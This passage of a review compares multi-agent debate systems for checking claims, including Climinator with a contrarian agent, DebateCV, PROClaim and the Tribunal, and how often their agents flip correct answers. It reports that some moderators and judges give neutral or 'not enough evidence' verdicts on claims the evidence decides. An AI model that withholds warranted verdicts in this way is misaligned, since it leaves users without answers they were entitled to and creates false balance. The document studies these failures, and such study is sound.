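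Climinator accepted 12 of the 14 correct claims without the contrarian, 11 in the four-to-one version and 10 in the one-to-one version. It accepted three incorrect claims without the contrarian, five in the four-to-one version and four in the one-to-one version. The contrarian therefore seems to have made the system less likely to accept correct claims and more likely to accept incorrect ones, but each shift involves only one or two claims.

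### Why three claims prove little

A loss of three claims could easily be chance. The smallest change that fits the totals is three harmful flips and no repairs, and even then, if flips and repairs were equally likely, all three changes would go the same way a quarter of the time. There were also only five wrong verdicts to begin with, so an opponent had little to repair, which is the difficulty behind the break-even condition.

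Leippold and colleagues do not report repeated runs, but the preprint's list of claims gives a rough idea of how much Climinator varies from run to run. The list repeats ten claims, so the test has 160 distinct claims instead of 170. On nine of the repeated claims, Climinator gave the same two-way verdict both times. On the tenth, a claim that the Earth has been cooling for 4,000 years, it answered "mostly accurate" once and "inaccurate" the other time. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a rerun can change a verdict.

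The expert labels also add some noise. The Amazon claim counts as an error because Climate Feedback rated it imprecise, but the site was assessing a longer version that gave a specific figure for how much of the forest was at risk. The claim is based on a study whose lead author commented that the statement "in itself is not a false representation of our work."

The design also makes it hard to say what caused the loss. Climinator scored 97.06% with the original mediator prompt, so the prompt and the contrarian changed together. Leippold and colleagues did not test the new prompt without the contrarian or replace the contrarian with another mainstream advocate. The new prompt no longer cast the mediator as a climate scientist, which may have made it worse at judging claims even without the contrarian. But keeping the original prompt might have made the contrarian more persuasive, because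 that prompt would have wrongly presented the NIPCC reports as reliable.

Some of the debate in the contrarian runs may also come from the new prompt, which told the mediator more firmly to keep asking questions. In one example under the original prompt, the mediator settled an apparent disagreement in a single pass. Climinator was checking a statement by Sultan Al Jaber, president of the COP28 climate summit, that no science shows a phase-out of fossil fuels is needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. The mediator recorded the AbsCC advocate as finding the statement mostly accurate, although the advocate's printed answer says "incorrect". The mediator then ruled the statement incorrect without asking any questions.

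### What happened between the rounds

The sharp fall in accuracy after round 1 came mostly from claims left without a verdict rather than from wrong verdicts. In the four-to-one version, the mediator decided 143 claims and got 142 right. It sent 25 back with follow-up questions and answered "not enough information" on two. (The preprint's prose describes 136 of the decided claims as "correct", but its table lists them as "incorrect", which fits the final totals.) In the one-to-one version, the mediator decided 104 claims and got 99 right, leaving 66 without a verdict. Those 66 include two claims missing from the published counts for that round, which add up to 168 instead of 170.

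More claims were left open when the contrarian faced fewer opponents, although the mediator was instructed not to count votes. Working alone, the contrarian opposed the scientists on 85 of the 170 claims, and the IPCC advocate was wrong or undecided on only 14. If they gave the same verdicts in the debate, the two advocates took opposite sides on at least 71 claims where the IPCC advocate was right. The mediator left at most 27 claims open in the four-to-one version, so it settled at least 44 of these disagreements at once. The same reasoning gives at least five in the one-to-one version. Either the mediator gave weight to the number of advocates on each side, or four collections of evidence persuaded it more than one did.

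If Climinator had stopped after one round, users of the one-to-one version would have seen an unresolved question on 39% of the claims, although scientists had already rated all of them. That resembles false balance more closely than anything in the final verdicts, and it would matter to a designer who allows only one round to save money.

No claims remained open after round 2. The preprint does not report whether the contrarian conceded or the mediator overruled it. Both ran on GPT-4, which got 160 claims right without any documents, and a prompt can discourage a model from using its knowledge but cannot remove it. Climinator's rules also favor a verdict, because the mediator must decide once the advocates stop changing their assessments. The convergence might therefore be much weaker on a topic that the underlying model has little knowledge of.

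### First-round disagreement as a warning

An opponent that doesn't improve accuracy could still be useful if its objections identified the claims the system was likely to get wrong. A fact-checker could then send those claims to a human expert and publish the others. Leippold and colleagues did not test this, but their tables allow a rough calculation. It assumes that verdicts settled in round 1 did not change in round 2, which the tables cannot confirm.

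In the four-to-one version, the system ended with eight errors. One was among the 143 settled verdicts, so the other seven must have been among the 27 open claims. An expert who checked only those 27 claims would have caught those seven errors.

However, the preprint's other figures for the same round contradict these counts. The published precision and recall fit a round with 150 settled claims, eight of them wrong, and 20 open claims. They also imply that round 1 rejected four correct claims and round 2 only three, so at least one settled verdict changed. If the verdicts changed as little as possible between the two rounds, one of the 20 open claims and seven of the 150 settled ones ended wrong. Both error rates are about 5%, so open claims would have been about as likely to end wrong as settled ones, and leaving a claim open would not have been a warning sign.

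| Derived from | Open after round 1, wrong at the end | Settled in round 1, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Four-to-one, verdict counts | 7 of 27 (26%) | 1 of 143 (0.7%) |
| Four-to-one, precision and recall | 1 of 20 (5%) | 7 of 150 (4.7%) |
| One-to-one | 3 of 66 (4.5%) | 5 of 104 (4.8%) |

In the one-to-one version, the counts are consistent with the precision and recall. An expert who checked all 66 open claims would have caught three of the eight errors, about as many as by checking 66 claims at random, so a claim being open did not help identify errors.

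That result is plausible because the contrarian objects when it finds grounds in the NIPCC reports, which contest many points that climate scientists consider settled. Its objections may therefore be a better sign of what denial literature covers than of which claims are difficult. Disagreement among the mainstream advocates could be a better guide to difficulty, but the original mediator never opened a debate in response to it.

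### What the verdicts leave out

The experiment did not measure confidence, so it can't show whether the contrarian lowered Climinator's confidence in verdicts it still got right. A crude test would be possible because every advocate rates evidence and agreement as high, medium or low, but Leippold and colleagues do not report how these ratings changed once the contrarian joined. The ratings might also be unreliable, since the prompt garbles the scale and links low evidence and low agreement to "very low uncertainty".

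Adding the contrarian could also have softened verdicts on climate myths from "incorrect" to "lacks context", which readers would take quite differently. Such a change would not affect accuracy when the ratings are merged into two classes. With seven categories, the original Climinator matched Climate Feedback on 62.94% of claims, but the preprint gives no such figure for the runs with the contrarian.

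Some claims may also be easier for a contrarian to obscure than others. *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest for systems that check climate claims against scientific literature, and finds that some climate disinformation is harder to verify than the rest. Climinator's test set includes claims on topics as different as a water-powered car and the rate of sea-level rise, but its results are not broken down by type of claim.

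GPT-4 is also an old model by 2026 standards. A newer mediator would probably know more climate science, but a newer contrarian might argue better, so it is hard to predict which way the result would shift.

### Later tests of the ratio

No independent replication of the contrarian experiment appears to have been published. Two later studies vary the balance between true and false information in similar systems, but neither includes an agent instructed to oppose the consensus.

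In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave each retrieved document to a separate agent. An aggregator, which does the mediator's job, summarized the agents' answers and sent the summary back for another round. An agent with a false document could drop its answer when the others challenged it. The system beat simpler retrieval methods by up to 15.8 points on a benchmark that tests resistance to false documents. In one test on that benchmark, the aggregator improved accuracy by 19%, while repeated rounds added 5.3%. A substantial gap remained, especially as the imbalance in supporting documents and misinformation grew.

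In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) varied the number of misinformed agents in three-agent debates by giving a false but relevant passage to none, one, two or all of the agents. The agents treated the passage as ordinary context, and none was told to deceive. Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a majority vote over three independent answers from the same model, with the same number of misinformed agents. The Climinator experiment lacks this baseline.

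With one misinformed agent out of three, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On questions of moral judgment, it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models when the debating agents voted on the final answer. Debate helped when most or all agents were misinformed, by up to 24 points for two of the models. These results suggest that a plain vote among Climinator's advocates might have handled a lone contrarian as well as the mediator did. A vote between one mainstream advocate and one contrarian would tie, so in that case the mediator had to decide.

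Becker and colleagues also traced how the false answers spread. When an agent disagreed with the misinformed agent, it was no more likely to switch to that agent's answer than to the answer of any other agent it disagreed with. The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed much more often. It disagreed with a given peer 50% to 93% of the time, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. An agent assigned to be a strict contrarian would disagree even more often.

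In these debates, a one-sentence warning that the context might be unreliable worked fairly well as a defense. It recovered up to 18 points when the agents voted and did no significant harm when the context was true. Neither of Climinator's mediator prompts includes such a warning. The original prompt describes every document as trustworthy, and the rewritten one describes them all, including the two NIPCC reports, as authoritative.

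## Debates between fixed opposing sides on claim-verification benchmarks

In the Climinator experiment, the contrarian had only five wrong verdicts to correct. On claim-verification benchmarks, which are collections of claims with known verdicts, a single model often gets a fifth or more of the claims wrong, so an opponent has many more errors to correct. Several research teams have used these benchmarks to test fixed-side debates, in which one agent has to attack every claim.

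The attacker in a debate with fixed sides has an easier job than an assigned contrarian, because it is right whenever the claim is false. In AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims from 50 fact-checking organizations, about three in five claims are refuted, according to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). An agent that attacks every claim in the benchmark is therefore right more often than not, so AVeriTeC is a good place to look for the benefits of opposition.

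### Moderators that avoid deciding

He, Li and colleagues (2026) modeled DebateCV, the system in *Debating Truth*, on the US fact-checking organization PolitiFact, whose staff debate a claim before rating it. One agent argues that the claim is true and the other that it is false, both using the same evidence. After each round, a judge, called the moderator, summarizes the arguments and either gives a verdict or calls another round, with a maximum of three. It chooses among AVeriTeC's four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking.

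The test used 500 claims. In the runs below, the agents read evidence that human annotators had collected, so the results did not depend on a search engine finding the crucial documents. Both debaters used GPT-4o mini, and the moderator's model varied.

| Accuracy on human-collected evidence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no extra training | 76.8% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 81.6% |
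| Vote of three, no extra training | 78.0% | 77.6% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Debate, untrained moderator | 66.6% | 61.4% | 74.6% | 78.8% |
| One model, trained on AVeriTeC | 80.4% | 80.0% | not run | not run |
| Debate, trained moderator | 83.4% | 82.0% | not run | not run |

With an untrained moderator, debate scored lower than the same model reading the evidence alone for all four models, by margins from 2.8 points for GPT-4o to 15.6 for Qwen. He and colleagues repeated the test on two sets of evidence that software had retrieved from the web, and debate again scored lower in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was GPT-4o on one set, where debate gained 1.6 points.

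Many of the errors were neutral verdicts on claims that the evidence could decide. On one of the retrieved sets, the untrained Llama moderator had a false-positive rate of 25.0% for "not enough evidence" and 6.3% for "conflicting evidence". It got 46.2% of verdicts wrong overall, so unwarranted neutrality probably accounts for more than half of its mistakes. He et al. suggest that the moderator avoids contradicting either debater. Whatever the cause, these verdicts create false balance by presenting decidable claims as open questions.

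Accuracy also fell as debates got longer. The same moderator was right on 69% of the claims it settled after one round, 38% after two and 31% after three. Claims that reach a third round are probably harder, so the extra arguments may not have caused the errors. But a request for another round was still a useful sign that the verdict might be wrong, unlike in the one-to-one version of Climinator. A fact-checker built like DebateCV could send long debates to a human.

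### What training the moderator changed

He and colleagues then trained the moderator to judge debates. They ran the untrained moderator on 3,068 AVeriTeC training claims and compared its verdicts with the human ones. For each of the 936 claims the moderator got wrong, GPT-4o wrote a justification that led from the debate to the correct verdict. The team then fine-tuned the moderator to produce the human verdicts and the justifications when shown the debates.

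Accuracy rose from 66.6% to 83.4% for Llama and from 61.4% to 82.0% for Qwen. Llama's false-positive rates for neutral verdicts on retrieved evidence fell to 0.4% and 1.1%. Llama did worse with only one kind of training example, reaching 76.4% accuracy when trained only on debates it had already judged correctly and 76.8% when trained only on the corrected errors.

These gains look like a strong case for debate, but most of the improvement only undid the damage. Llama's 16.8-point rise divides into three parts:

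- 10.2 points recovered what the untrained debate had lost against a single untrained model.
- 3.6 points are what a single Llama model also gained from training on AVeriTeC, in a system called HerO.
- 3.0 points remain as the advantage of the trained debate over the trained single model.

For Qwen, the same division gives 15.6, 3.0 and 2.0 points. The last part is larger on retrieved evidence, between 2.6 and 5.8 points, and He and colleagues found it statistically significant throughout. It makes sense that debate would help more when the evidence is noisy and easier to misread.

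The attacker, the agent arguing against the claim, found evidence that single models missed. One claim was that New Zealand's Abortion Act places no duty on doctors to treat a baby who survives the procedure. Both single-model systems accepted it because parliament had rejected amendments that would have added such a duty. The attacker pointed to an existing provision in the Act that requires care, and the moderator correctly ruled the claim refuted.

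The attacker has to argue against a claim even when it is true. For the claim that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020, the attacker argued that "confirmed" could mean the day she took up her duties, October 27. The trained moderator dismissed this objection. A contrarian on a settled scientific question would make this kind of objection every time, and the results without training suggest that many judges would give it too much weight.

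Debate may also produce better explanations. He and colleagues asked 36 people with postgraduate training in communications or journalism to rate justifications from DebateCV and HerO on a five-point scale. DebateCV scored 3.67 to HerO's 2.60 for use of evidence, and 3.07 to 2.22 for acknowledging uncertainty. However, both systems had judged all 50 claims in this test correctly, so the ratings don't show how persuasive a justification for a wrong verdict would be.

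### A courtroom for COVID-19 claims

Of these systems, PROClaim has the subject closest to settled science. It checks claims about COVID-19 against abstracts from the medical database PubMed. Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026) modeled it on a trial in *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification*. A Plaintiff argues for the claim and a Defense argues against it. Either side can call an expert witness, played by another model, and a separate critic scores both sides. The two sides then switch roles and argue the whole case again. Then three judges, each running on a different model, vote on the verdict.

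In every round of the trial, each side names a gap in the evidence and proposes a search, and the system adds only results that differ enough from the evidence it already has. Chowdhury and colleagues call this progressive retrieval. They tested the system on 120 claims from the Check-COVID benchmark, then removed one component at a time.

| System | Claims right, of 120 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
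| One GPT-5-mini call with retrieved evidence | 103 | 85.8% |
| PROClaim, complete | 98 | 81.7% |
| PROClaim without self-critique by the debaters | 97 | 80.8% |
| One DeepSeek-V3.2 call with retrieved evidence | 96 | 80.0% |
| PROClaim with one judge | 94 | 78.3% |
| PROClaim without the swap of sides | 93 | 77.5% |
| PROClaim without progressive retrieval | 89 | 74.2% |
| Standard debate, two agents and one judge | 86 | 71.7% |

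PROClaim beat the standard debate by 10 points, and Chowdhury and colleagues attribute 7.5 of those points to progressive retrieval. But the losses from removing each of four components add up to 15.8 points, so they can't be treated as shares of the 10. Each debate in the run without progressive retrieval also lasted exactly three rounds, while the complete system could stop early or continue to ten. Retrieval is still the most likely main cause of the 7.5-point loss, because the average pool of evidence shrank from 67.5 items to 37.5 without it. Swapping sides also helped partly by adding evidence. Without the swap, the pool fell to 54 items, and Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the second debate finds evidence the first one missed.

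In the top row, a single call to GPT-5-mini, the same model that played the Plaintiff, got five more claims right than the entire PROClaim courtroom. The standard debate got ten fewer right than a single call to DeepSeek, although the debate also had less evidence. Chowdhury and colleagues reply that a single call lacks a record of the reasoning and any check on its consistency. Those features help a person who has to audit a verdict, but they are not advantages in accuracy. PROClaim also used about 211,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per claim, compared with 19,000 for the standard debate.

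Chance could also explain much of the ranking. Three runs of the complete system scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%, a spread of 16 points. The 81.7% in the table comes from the majority verdict across the three runs. The system's five-claim gap behind GPT-5-mini and several of the losses from removing components are well within that spread.

PROClaim's scoring also hides abstentions by counting a judge's "inconclusive" verdict as "supported". Chowdhury and colleagues justify this on the principle that a claim stands until someone refutes it. All 120 claims were either true or false, and Hermes 3 in particular often answered "inconclusive" on true ones, which the rule scores as correct. The rule would also turn an abstention on a false claim into an endorsement, an error that would be hard to accept in a published fact-check. Before this rule is applied, all three judges return "refuted" or "inconclusive"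 too often, much like DebateCV's untrained moderators. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to caution that the models acquired in training.

Chowdhury and colleagues report good calibration, with an ECE of 0.034. Their system computes confidence mostly from how many judges agreed, then adds the judges' quality ratings and adjusts for the debaters' consistency and self-critiques. It does not ask a judge how sure it is. The team chose the weights that gave the lowest ECE on separate development claims. The method's weak point is that judges can agree more while being less accurate. When the team removed progressive retrieval, agreement among the judges rose from 0.47 to 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, while accuracy fell by 7.5 points. A formula based mostly on agreement would tend to assign more confidence to those less accurate verdicts.

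### Debating only when the sources disagree

DebateCV and PROClaim debate every claim, including those that don't need it. The health-misinformation checker that splits its articles into supporting and refuting sets has a first stage to prevent this. A language model assesses each retrieved article separately, and the system combines the results into a score for how far the articles agree. The opposing agents debate only if the score falls below a preset threshold. The checker's developers report that the two stages together outperform their baselines.

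This design fits the break-even condition well, because a single judge probably makes more of its errors on claims where the sources disagree. When most sources agree, the opponent never speaks, whether the claim states the consensus or denies it.

However, this protection depends on the quality of the search. If the search returns a reasonable sample of the research on global warming, the score will be high. If it returns blog posts by climate skeptics alongside scientific papers, the score may drop below the threshold and start a scientifically unjustified debate.

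### The same evidence for every method

A debate uses several times as much computation as a single answer and often brings in more evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues held the evidence constant and measured the difference in computation. For each of 300 AVeriTeC claims, they prepared one packet that mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims. Every method read the same packet, and none could search. The sample held 105 supported claims, 105 refuted claims, and 45 each for "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence", so giving the same answer every time would score at most 35%.

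The study compared a single judge, a vote of five, and a multi-role procedure called a Tribunal. The vote asks the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time. In the Tribunal, an Advocate makes the strongest case that the evidence supports the claim. A Challenger reads the same material without seeing the Advocate's reply and looks for counterevidence, missing qualifications and errors of context. Both must back each finding with exact quotations.

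The Challenger is closer to a skeptical reviewer than to a contrarian like the negative debater in DebateCV. Its prompt lets it conclude that the claim is true and includes the instruction "Never manufacture an opposing position." The study therefore tests a much milder form of opposition than DebateCV does.

Each finding has to pass two checks. First, ordinary code confirms that the quotation appears word for word in the passage. This catches invented quotations but not misinterpreted ones. Second, another model, the Auditor, sees the claim, the passages and the quotations, but not who proposed them or which side they were supposed to help. It decides whether the quotations show the claim to be true, show it to be false, or show neither. The code accepts the finding only if the Auditor's reading matches the proposer's and certain rules about dates and numbers are met.

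The code then derives the verdict. If every accepted finding supports the same verdict, the Tribunal issues a decided verdict, which Pavlíček and colleagues call a certificate. If no finding is accepted, it abstains. Because the Auditor is not told what to conclude, a persuasive speech from either side cannot directly affect the verdict.

| Method, with the same 9-billion-parameter model | Right, of 300 | Change against one judge, in points (95% interval) | Tokens per claim |
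|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | | 3,754 |
| Vote of five | 196 | +3.3 (+0.3 to +6.7) | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | −7.3 (−12.7 to −2.0) | 17,244 |
| Judge, replaced by the Tribunal when it decides | 195 | +3.0 (0.0 to +6.0) | about 21,000 |

A vote over repeated judgments gave the same small improvement as corrections by the Tribunal's Advocate, Challenger and Auditor, with a similar amount of computation. Neither gain is large relative to the noise, since the single judge and the vote disagreed on 8% of the claims when only the order of the passages had changed. In an earlier comparison by the same team, using retrieved web pages, the Tribunal judged three fewer claims correctly than a single judge on each of two sets of 100, while making about twelve times as many model calls.

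On its own, the Tribunal did worse than the single judge because it abstained so often. Pavlíček and colleagues tested it on 300 claims with six different assignments of models to roles, and it got 153 to 164 claims right and abstained on 131 to 148. With the 9-billion-parameter model in every role, 78% of the verdicts it did give were right, about the same as the single judge's 75%. But it abstained on 132 claims, and the single judge had been right on 63 of them.

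Some abstentions had little to do with doubt about the claim. One claim was that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the packet gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three single judges refuted it without difficulty. In one Tribunal, the Advocate and the Challenger both quoted the figures as refuting the claim, and the Auditor agreed. The Tribunal still abstained because a rule required the claim to state the period of the comparison, which it did not. It also abstained under the other five assignments.

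Even without a debate, a judge can be reluctant to call a claim supported or refuted. Judging alone, a larger 27-billion-parameter model from the same family answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, against 93 for the smaller model, and got only 156 claims right overall. One supported claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the event and the eight-month sentences but didn't name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, while the larger one declined to because the names were missing.

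This matters for DebateCV because He and colleagues thought its moderators stayed neutral to avoid conflict with the debaters. Some of that neutrality may instead come from the model's own standard of proof, or from a prompt that defines "supported" strictly. Pavlíček and colleagues developed their judge prompt on the smaller model, and they note that a different prompt might have closed the gap.

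### Correct verdicts that the Tribunal overturned

The Tribunal's certificates sometimes replaced the judge's correct verdicts with wrong ones. Before the experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues had set a limit of two such harmful flips per hundred correct verdicts. All six versions exceeded it, with 3.8 to 5.1 per hundred, or six to eight verdicts per version.

With the smaller model in every role, the Tribunal overturned 7 of the judge's 186 correct verdicts, or 3.8%. The totals imply that it also repaired 16 of the 114 wrong ones, or 14%. Wrong verdicts were thus 3.7 times as likely to be repaired as correct ones were to be overturned. A judge with 62% accuracy breaks even at a ratio of 1.6, so accuracy rose. At the same two rates, the gain would disappear once the judge was right about 79% of the time. A judge at 97%, like Climinator without its contrarian, would fall to about 93.8%.

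Those rates would probably differ on easier claims, where correct verdicts should be harder to overturn. Even with a quotation check, a blind Auditor and a Challenger that may not invent objections, the Tribunal flips nearly four correct verdicts in a hundred. At that rate, a judge with 97% accuracy would lose more correct verdicts than it could gain by fixing all its errors.

The opposing role seems to have mattered little. When Pavlíček and colleagues changed the models that proposed findings but kept the Auditor, between 8% and 10% of claims changed from right to wrong or the reverse, no more than when they reordered the passages. Changing the Auditor's size while keeping the proposers affected about 20%. One version used Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as the Challenger, although it had been by far the weakest judge on its own, with 99 claims right. Its outcomes matched those of another version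 with the same Auditor on 95% of the claims. The blind Auditor may explain this, since it keeps a poor Challenger from doing harm but also leaves a good one little influence.

Other designers hope to make opposition more useful by mixing models. *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning*, by Lo, Shalin and colleagues, builds its support and refutation teams from several different language models to avoid the groupthink of identical agents. The controlled study's results suggest that using models from different developers is not enough to avoid it. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4, each judging alone, were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The errors of the two differently sized Qwen models overlapped less. A designer who wants real disagreement would have to measure which models make different mistakes.

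The checks also did not stop the Tribunal from deciding claims without grounds. In a second test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the annotators' evidence from the packets and left only the passages about other claims. The single judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the Tribunal decided 38. One of those claims was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. The Advocate and the Challenger both quoted this passage out of context as evidence against the claim, although the Challenger's instructions included looking for errors of context. The Auditor agreed, so the Tribunal ruled the claim refuted. A larger Auditor rejected the same quotation and reduced the number of decided claims to 25.

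### How much of the gain belongs to the opponent

None of these studies isolates the opponent's effect, because DebateCV always has a negative debater, all four reduced versions of PROClaim keep the Defense, and every Tribunal has a Challenger. The comparisons do allow an estimate of how much of the effect remains after other causes are removed.

In DebateCV, training is the largest of those causes. The remaining 2 to 3 points on good evidence, and up to 5.8 on retrieved evidence, come from the debate as a whole, which adds a supporter, an attacker and at least two more readings of the evidence. A one-round debate takes three model calls, the same as a vote of three. He and colleagues tried such a vote only with untrained models, where it added up to 1.2 points on good evidence. A vote among three trained models might have closed part of the gap. In PROClaim, the more visible causes are retrieval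 and the panel of judges. With all its courtroom features removed, PROClaim becomes a standard debate that does worse than one call to either of two ordinary models.

The Tribunal study comes closest to holding everything else constant. The whole structure gained 3 points, and a vote of five matched that gain. The breakdown by verdict is also unfavorable to the Challenger. An agent that searches for counterevidence should help most with false claims, but the Tribunal alone refuted only 61 of the 105 false claims, compared with 74 for the single judge and 83 for the vote. On the 105 true claims, it nearly matched the judge, at 69 against 72.

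An experiment could settle the question by replacing DebateCV's negative debater with a second agent that reads the evidence and reports what it finds. Retraining the moderator on those exchanges would keep the comparison fair. The researchers would need to report results for true and false claims separately. On true claims, the negative debater acts as an assigned contrarian, and the number of correct "supported" verdicts that turn into "refuted" or "not enough evidence" would measure the harm directly.

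## Experiments that change how much agents disagree

Each benchmark system gave its opponent one fixed role, so the results can't show whether a milder or less frequent opponent would do better. Other researchers have varied disagreement directly, mostly on exam questions, general knowledge and logic puzzles. Few of their debates include an assigned contrarian, but the researchers measure how often agents drop correct answers when others disagree and how often they correct wrong ones. These are the two rates in the break-even condition.

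### A devil that mostly agrees

Liang and colleagues designed the angel-and-devil debate, published in 2023, to make agents consider answers they would not have reached alone. A judge picks the final answer and can stop the debate early.

Smit and colleagues compared this design with six other methods, all on GPT-3.5. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the best version of the design scored 58%. A single agent scored up to 60%, and the best method, which combines several independent answers without debate, scored 65%.

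The researchers then added "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" to the devil's prompt. On 376 of the exam questions, raising X improved the design's accuracy by about 15%. With X at 90, the design went from the worst of the seven methods to the best on the full MedQA set. The setting also worked for GPT-4 but not for the open model Mixtral 8x7B. The 376 questions are part of MedQA, so the researchers scored the prompt partly on questions they had used to tune it, which probably inflates the final result somewhat.

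The design improved on medical questions because its devil's advocate agreed 90% of the time and so mostly stopped opposing.

The pattern reversed on a test of 50 arithmetic puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong, where a devil that disagreed strongly did better. Each puzzle offered two possible answers, and a single agent scored 50%, the same as chance. With only two options, a devil that opposes a wrong answer has to argue for the right one, whereas on a four-option medical question it can argue for another wrong answer. True-or-false claims also have two options, but a fact-checker that is right 97% of the time starts from a wrong answer far less often than the single agent did on the puzzles.

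Later studies also count the answers that agents change during a debate, and some compare debate with the same amount of solitary reasoning. They have found that debate can lead agents to abandon correct answers even when no agent is told to oppose the others.

### Agents that abandon correct answers

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates among three cooperative agents. Each agent answered a question, read the others' reasoning and answered again, for two rounds, and the majority decided the group's answer. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. The researchers drew 100 questions each from CommonsenseQA, the exam-style test MMLU, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives the accuracy of the majority answer before and after discussion.

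| Group of three | Commonsense | MMLU | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini only | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Llama only | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Mistral only | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

The study tested ten groups on three sets of questions. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on commonsense questions. Many of the changes are no larger than the noise between runs, but the losses of five points or more are harder to dismiss, especially because the debates used nine answers per question and the vote before discussion used three.

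Agents that changed their answers switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. These harmful changes were most frequent when no other agent shared the correct answer, and became rarer as more agents agreed with it. According to Wynn and colleagues, *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, a 2025 paper by Yao and colleagues, found that agents disagreed less as a debate went on, and that this decline was associated with lower accuracy.

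Wynn and colleagues also tried to make agents put less weight on agreement. They adapted a finding from political science that paying survey respondents for correct answers reduces partisan bias. In the prompt, they promised each agent a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and told it to maximize the total. Harmful flips did not fall significantly, and in many cases they increased.

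*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports far better results for debate. It used logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie, and a spy may do either. Three agents first assigned a role to every character, then debated the characters one at a time. The group's accuracy rose from 17.3% to 69.3% on puzzles with four characters and from 3.3% to 36.0% on puzzles with eight. Individual agents' accuracy also rose, from 35.3% to 77.1% on the four-character puzzles.

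Not all of this improvement comes from the exchange of arguments. An agent that works through a puzzle character by character reasons for longer than it did for its first answer, and the study has no condition in which agents do this alone. The agents also start with so few correct answers (17.3%) that debate improves the group's accuracy even if a correct answer is four times as likely to become wrong as a wrong answer is to become correct.

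The study's measurements of majority pressure are more informative about opponents. Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority ended with the correct answer 34.4% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5 mini, and only 3.6% with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These corrections were rare, but they contributed more to a puzzle's final accuracy than any other kind of change.

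A devil's advocate is meant to produce such reversals, but they can do little good on settled claims, where the majority is seldom wrong. If a group is right on 97 of 100 claims and overturns its errors 34.4% of the time, it corrects about one claim. Its accuracy improves only if it also overturns fewer than about 1.1% of its correct verdicts.

### What a unanimous answer is worth

Agents that talk to each other may come to agree without gathering more evidence. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Who Convinced Whom?* with three small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Three copies of one model answered each question, then debated for three rounds. In a control condition called reflection, the same agents reconsidered their answers for three rounds without seeing each other's. A third method took the majority of the three opening answers.

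Debate beat the opening vote by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma. Llama gained 0.5 points, which could be chance. Batra and colleagues describe the vote as matched to the debate in computation, but it uses three answers per question and the debate uses twelve. Reflection, where a model reconsiders its answer alone, is a fairer comparison because its computation is closer to that of debate. The gains over reflection were also inconclusive for Qwen and Gemma. They were clearer for Llama, mainly because it became less accurate when it reconsidered alone.

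A clearer difference was that all three agents agreed on the same wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. When a group started split 2–1 and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

To express how much a group's agreement is worth, Batra and colleagues calculated the number of independent voters to which three agents are equivalent. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' correctness on the same question, that number is

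$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

The three agents count as three when their errors are independent ($\rho = 0$) and as one when they are always right or wrong together ($\rho = 1$). If each agent is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with independent errors, but only 80% of the time with perfectly correlated errors.

On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. A fact-checker that reports "all three agents agree" after a long debate is therefore reporting little more than one opinion. It can avoid this by recording the agents' answers before they read each other's.

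The same study found that agents often settle on a new answer before they write their reasons. When agents were about to change their answer, the researchers made them answer immediately after reading the others' messages. For Qwen, the immediate answer matched the eventual one in 65.4% of the changes during debate, compared with 22.3% during reflection. The written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to what persuaded the agent, which makes it harder to trace a contrarian's influence from a transcript.

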